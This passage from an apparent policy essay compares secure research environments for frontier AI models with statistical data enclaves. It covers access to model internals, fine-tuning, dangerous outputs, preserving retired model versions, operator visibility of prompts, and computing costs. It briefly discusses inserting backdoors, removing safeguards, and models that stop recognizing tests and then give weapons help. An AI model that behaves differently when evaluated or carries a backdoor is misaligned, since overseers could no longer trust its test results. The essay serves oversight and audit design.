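Hurel and colleagues nevertheless rate write access to a model's internals as the riskiest type. Someone who can change a model could remove its safeguards or insert a backdoor, and every later user would get the altered version.

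Most of that risk disappears if the changes are temporary, as they are under NNsight. NNsight also limits the operations researchers can run, which lets them share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare it with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers run any code on a model. Each Garçon user needs a separate copy because arbitrary code could interfere with other people's work. A restricted list of operations should also be easier for a developer to check.

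Fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues value for bringing out hidden harmful abilities, is different because it changes the weights. The developer could give the researcher a separate copy that no customer would use, let her fine-tune and test it inside the environment, and delete it afterward. The researcher might still get the copy to produce something dangerous, and secure environments built for statistical data have no procedure for that.

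### Dangerous answers

A statistical office checks whether a table identifies somebody, but a facility for AI research would also have to check whether an output could help somebody make a weapon, such as a nerve agent. If the researcher's experiment works, the model will no longer recognize the tests and could start giving detailed help of this kind. A limit on outgoing data would not stop two thousand words of instructions, because they take up less space than her probe.

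She can usually report the finding without the text. It is important for the public to know that the model gave usable help in 30 of 100 attempts, and this figure is of little use to a criminal. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous capability within an agreed number of hours, and that the two coordinate any disclosure. This is sensible for the instructions the model produced, but the finding needs a publication deadline, or the developer could cite the danger to delay it indefinitely.

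Somebody still has to read the model's answers to judge whether they would work, and a secure room is the best place to do that. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, in a proposal on the Alignment Forum, describe the rooms that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings before entering. They can work freely inside but cannot bring paper or storage devices in or out. In such a room, a chemist could read everything the model wrote and leave with little more than a score and what she remembers.

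A room like this would also suit research that is hard to plan, because the researcher could look through activations by hand and follow up on whatever seemed odd. The drawbacks are cost and inconvenience. Volkov and colleagues think that secure rooms in universities and AI hubs could easily be worth the money, but they leave the cost analysis to later work. They also don't know how much slower an auditor would work in one, and mention possibilities from 20% slower to ten times slower.

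Their cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's system but not to a printer or memory stick. The researcher could use it at her university. She could still photograph the screen, so the laptop seems better suited to studying activations than to reading weapons instructions.

Volkov and colleagues were responding partly to the January 2024 leak of a model from the French company Mistral. It had 70 billion weights, like the one in the example. Mistral had reportedly shared it with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it. These companies were business partners developing applications rather than auditors, but as with LLaMA, Mistral had no control over the copies.

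### Models that disappear

Slow review can ruin a study of a frontier model, but it only inconveniences an economist, whose tax records will still exist next year. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and by mid-November its customers were using Fable 5.2. At the pace of the statistical research centers, a researcher studying Fable 5 would have waited about three of those five months for reviews.

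Replication is harder still, because nobody can repeat a study of a closed model after the company retires it, as Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They cite an experiment that compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance at identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60% between versions with the same name. Both versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so other researchers cannot check the result.

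The best remedy is for developers to preserve the versions that researchers have studied. Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that companies keep models stable and available to researchers after newer ones come out. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, promises lasting access to it and backs that promise with assurances.

Storage is not a serious obstacle, since the weights in the example would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping an old model loaded on expensive chips would cost far more, but the model only has to run when somebody needs it. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, researchers can already load open models on demand, including checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training).

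Researchers need more than a model's weights to repeat an experiment exactly. Michaelov and colleagues explain that different hardware, software and numerical precision can change a model's behavior. A commercial chatbot also includes hidden instructions, filters and sometimes other models. If it refuses a request, a researcher who sees only the answer may not know which part caused the refusal. The developer should therefore save these additional components along with the weights, and let researchers run the model without them.

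Outsiders also need to know that the preserved model is the one they asked for. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about its design. Researchers would still have to trust the company to apply the identifiers honestly. Leakage can help with this check. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) argues that patterns in a model's outputs can serve as a signature that lets customers detect some changes to the model. A developer that stopped all leakage would also remove this check, though a hardware enclave could provide another.

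Anyone with enough computing power can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists independent replication among the benefits of open release, but acknowledges that outsiders can't repeat a model's training without the data and code. Preserving a closed model would give approved researchers some of the same benefit. Other researchers who wanted to check their results would also have to apply for access, so developers should approve replications faster than new studies.

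### What the operator can see

The operator of a secure environment can see what researchers do in it. This is mostly harmless at the Census Bureau, which gains nothing from knowing which regressions an economist tried. But an AI developer that sees a researcher's prompts could train its next model to pass her tests.

Hurel and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the logs to protect against theft. They make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for this, but a log that contains the prompts would show the developer what an evaluator may want to hide.

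Deleting the prompts is not enough if the developer keeps the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) describes a method that recovers exact prompts from the activations of GPT-2 Small. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly and concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the original text. These results may not carry over fully, because GPT-2 is a small, old model and the researcher's prompts are fifty times longer than those ten-token prompts. But a developer has the model's weights and plenty of computing power, so it is well placed to attempt the recovery.

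This also affects what she may take home. If her prompts included real users' conversations, someone might recover those from the recorded activations, so they would need the same protection as the conversations.

One solution is for a neutral intermediary to run the environment. Bau envisions hosts with no incentive to compete with the developer or the model's users, though the developer would have to trust these hosts with its weights. A hardware enclave could remove the need for such a host, but evaluators in Google's 2026 pilot had no access to the model's activations.

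Until someone combines an enclave with access to internals, the developer could log what kinds of operation the researcher runs and how much data she takes out, but not her prompts. A clean team could open the full record if something looked suspicious. The researcher would still have to trust that team, and some misuse would show up only in the prompts, so this arrangement suits tests of political bias better than tests involving biological weapons.

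### Computing costs

A table of employment by industry takes very little computing, but the model in the example needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Once the model is loaded, the recording takes fairly little computing. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so 5 million tokens require roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Two modern data-center chips could do that in well under an hour.

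Larger models and fine-tuning cost much more. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internal workings of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of general knowledge, although much better open models were available. They attribute this partly to engineering and computing obstacles.

Sharing a loaded model considerably reduces costs, and researchers outside the United States have begun to copy the idea. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European pilot that uses NNsight and is compatible with NDIF. It runs on Nvidia RTX A6000 chips and handles requests in the order they arrive. This works when most requests are short, but on a busy frontier model a few large fine-tuning jobs could delay everyone else. The developer would then need to ration time by merit, as INCITE does.

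It is less clear who should pay. One doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that even ordinary API experiments can get "pretty expensive" without credits from OpenAI, especially when the results have to be statistically significant. Credits pay for the model's answers, but studying its activations also requires engineers to maintain the environment and reviewers to check the outputs. A developer that offers access voluntarily can cut these staff when money is short.
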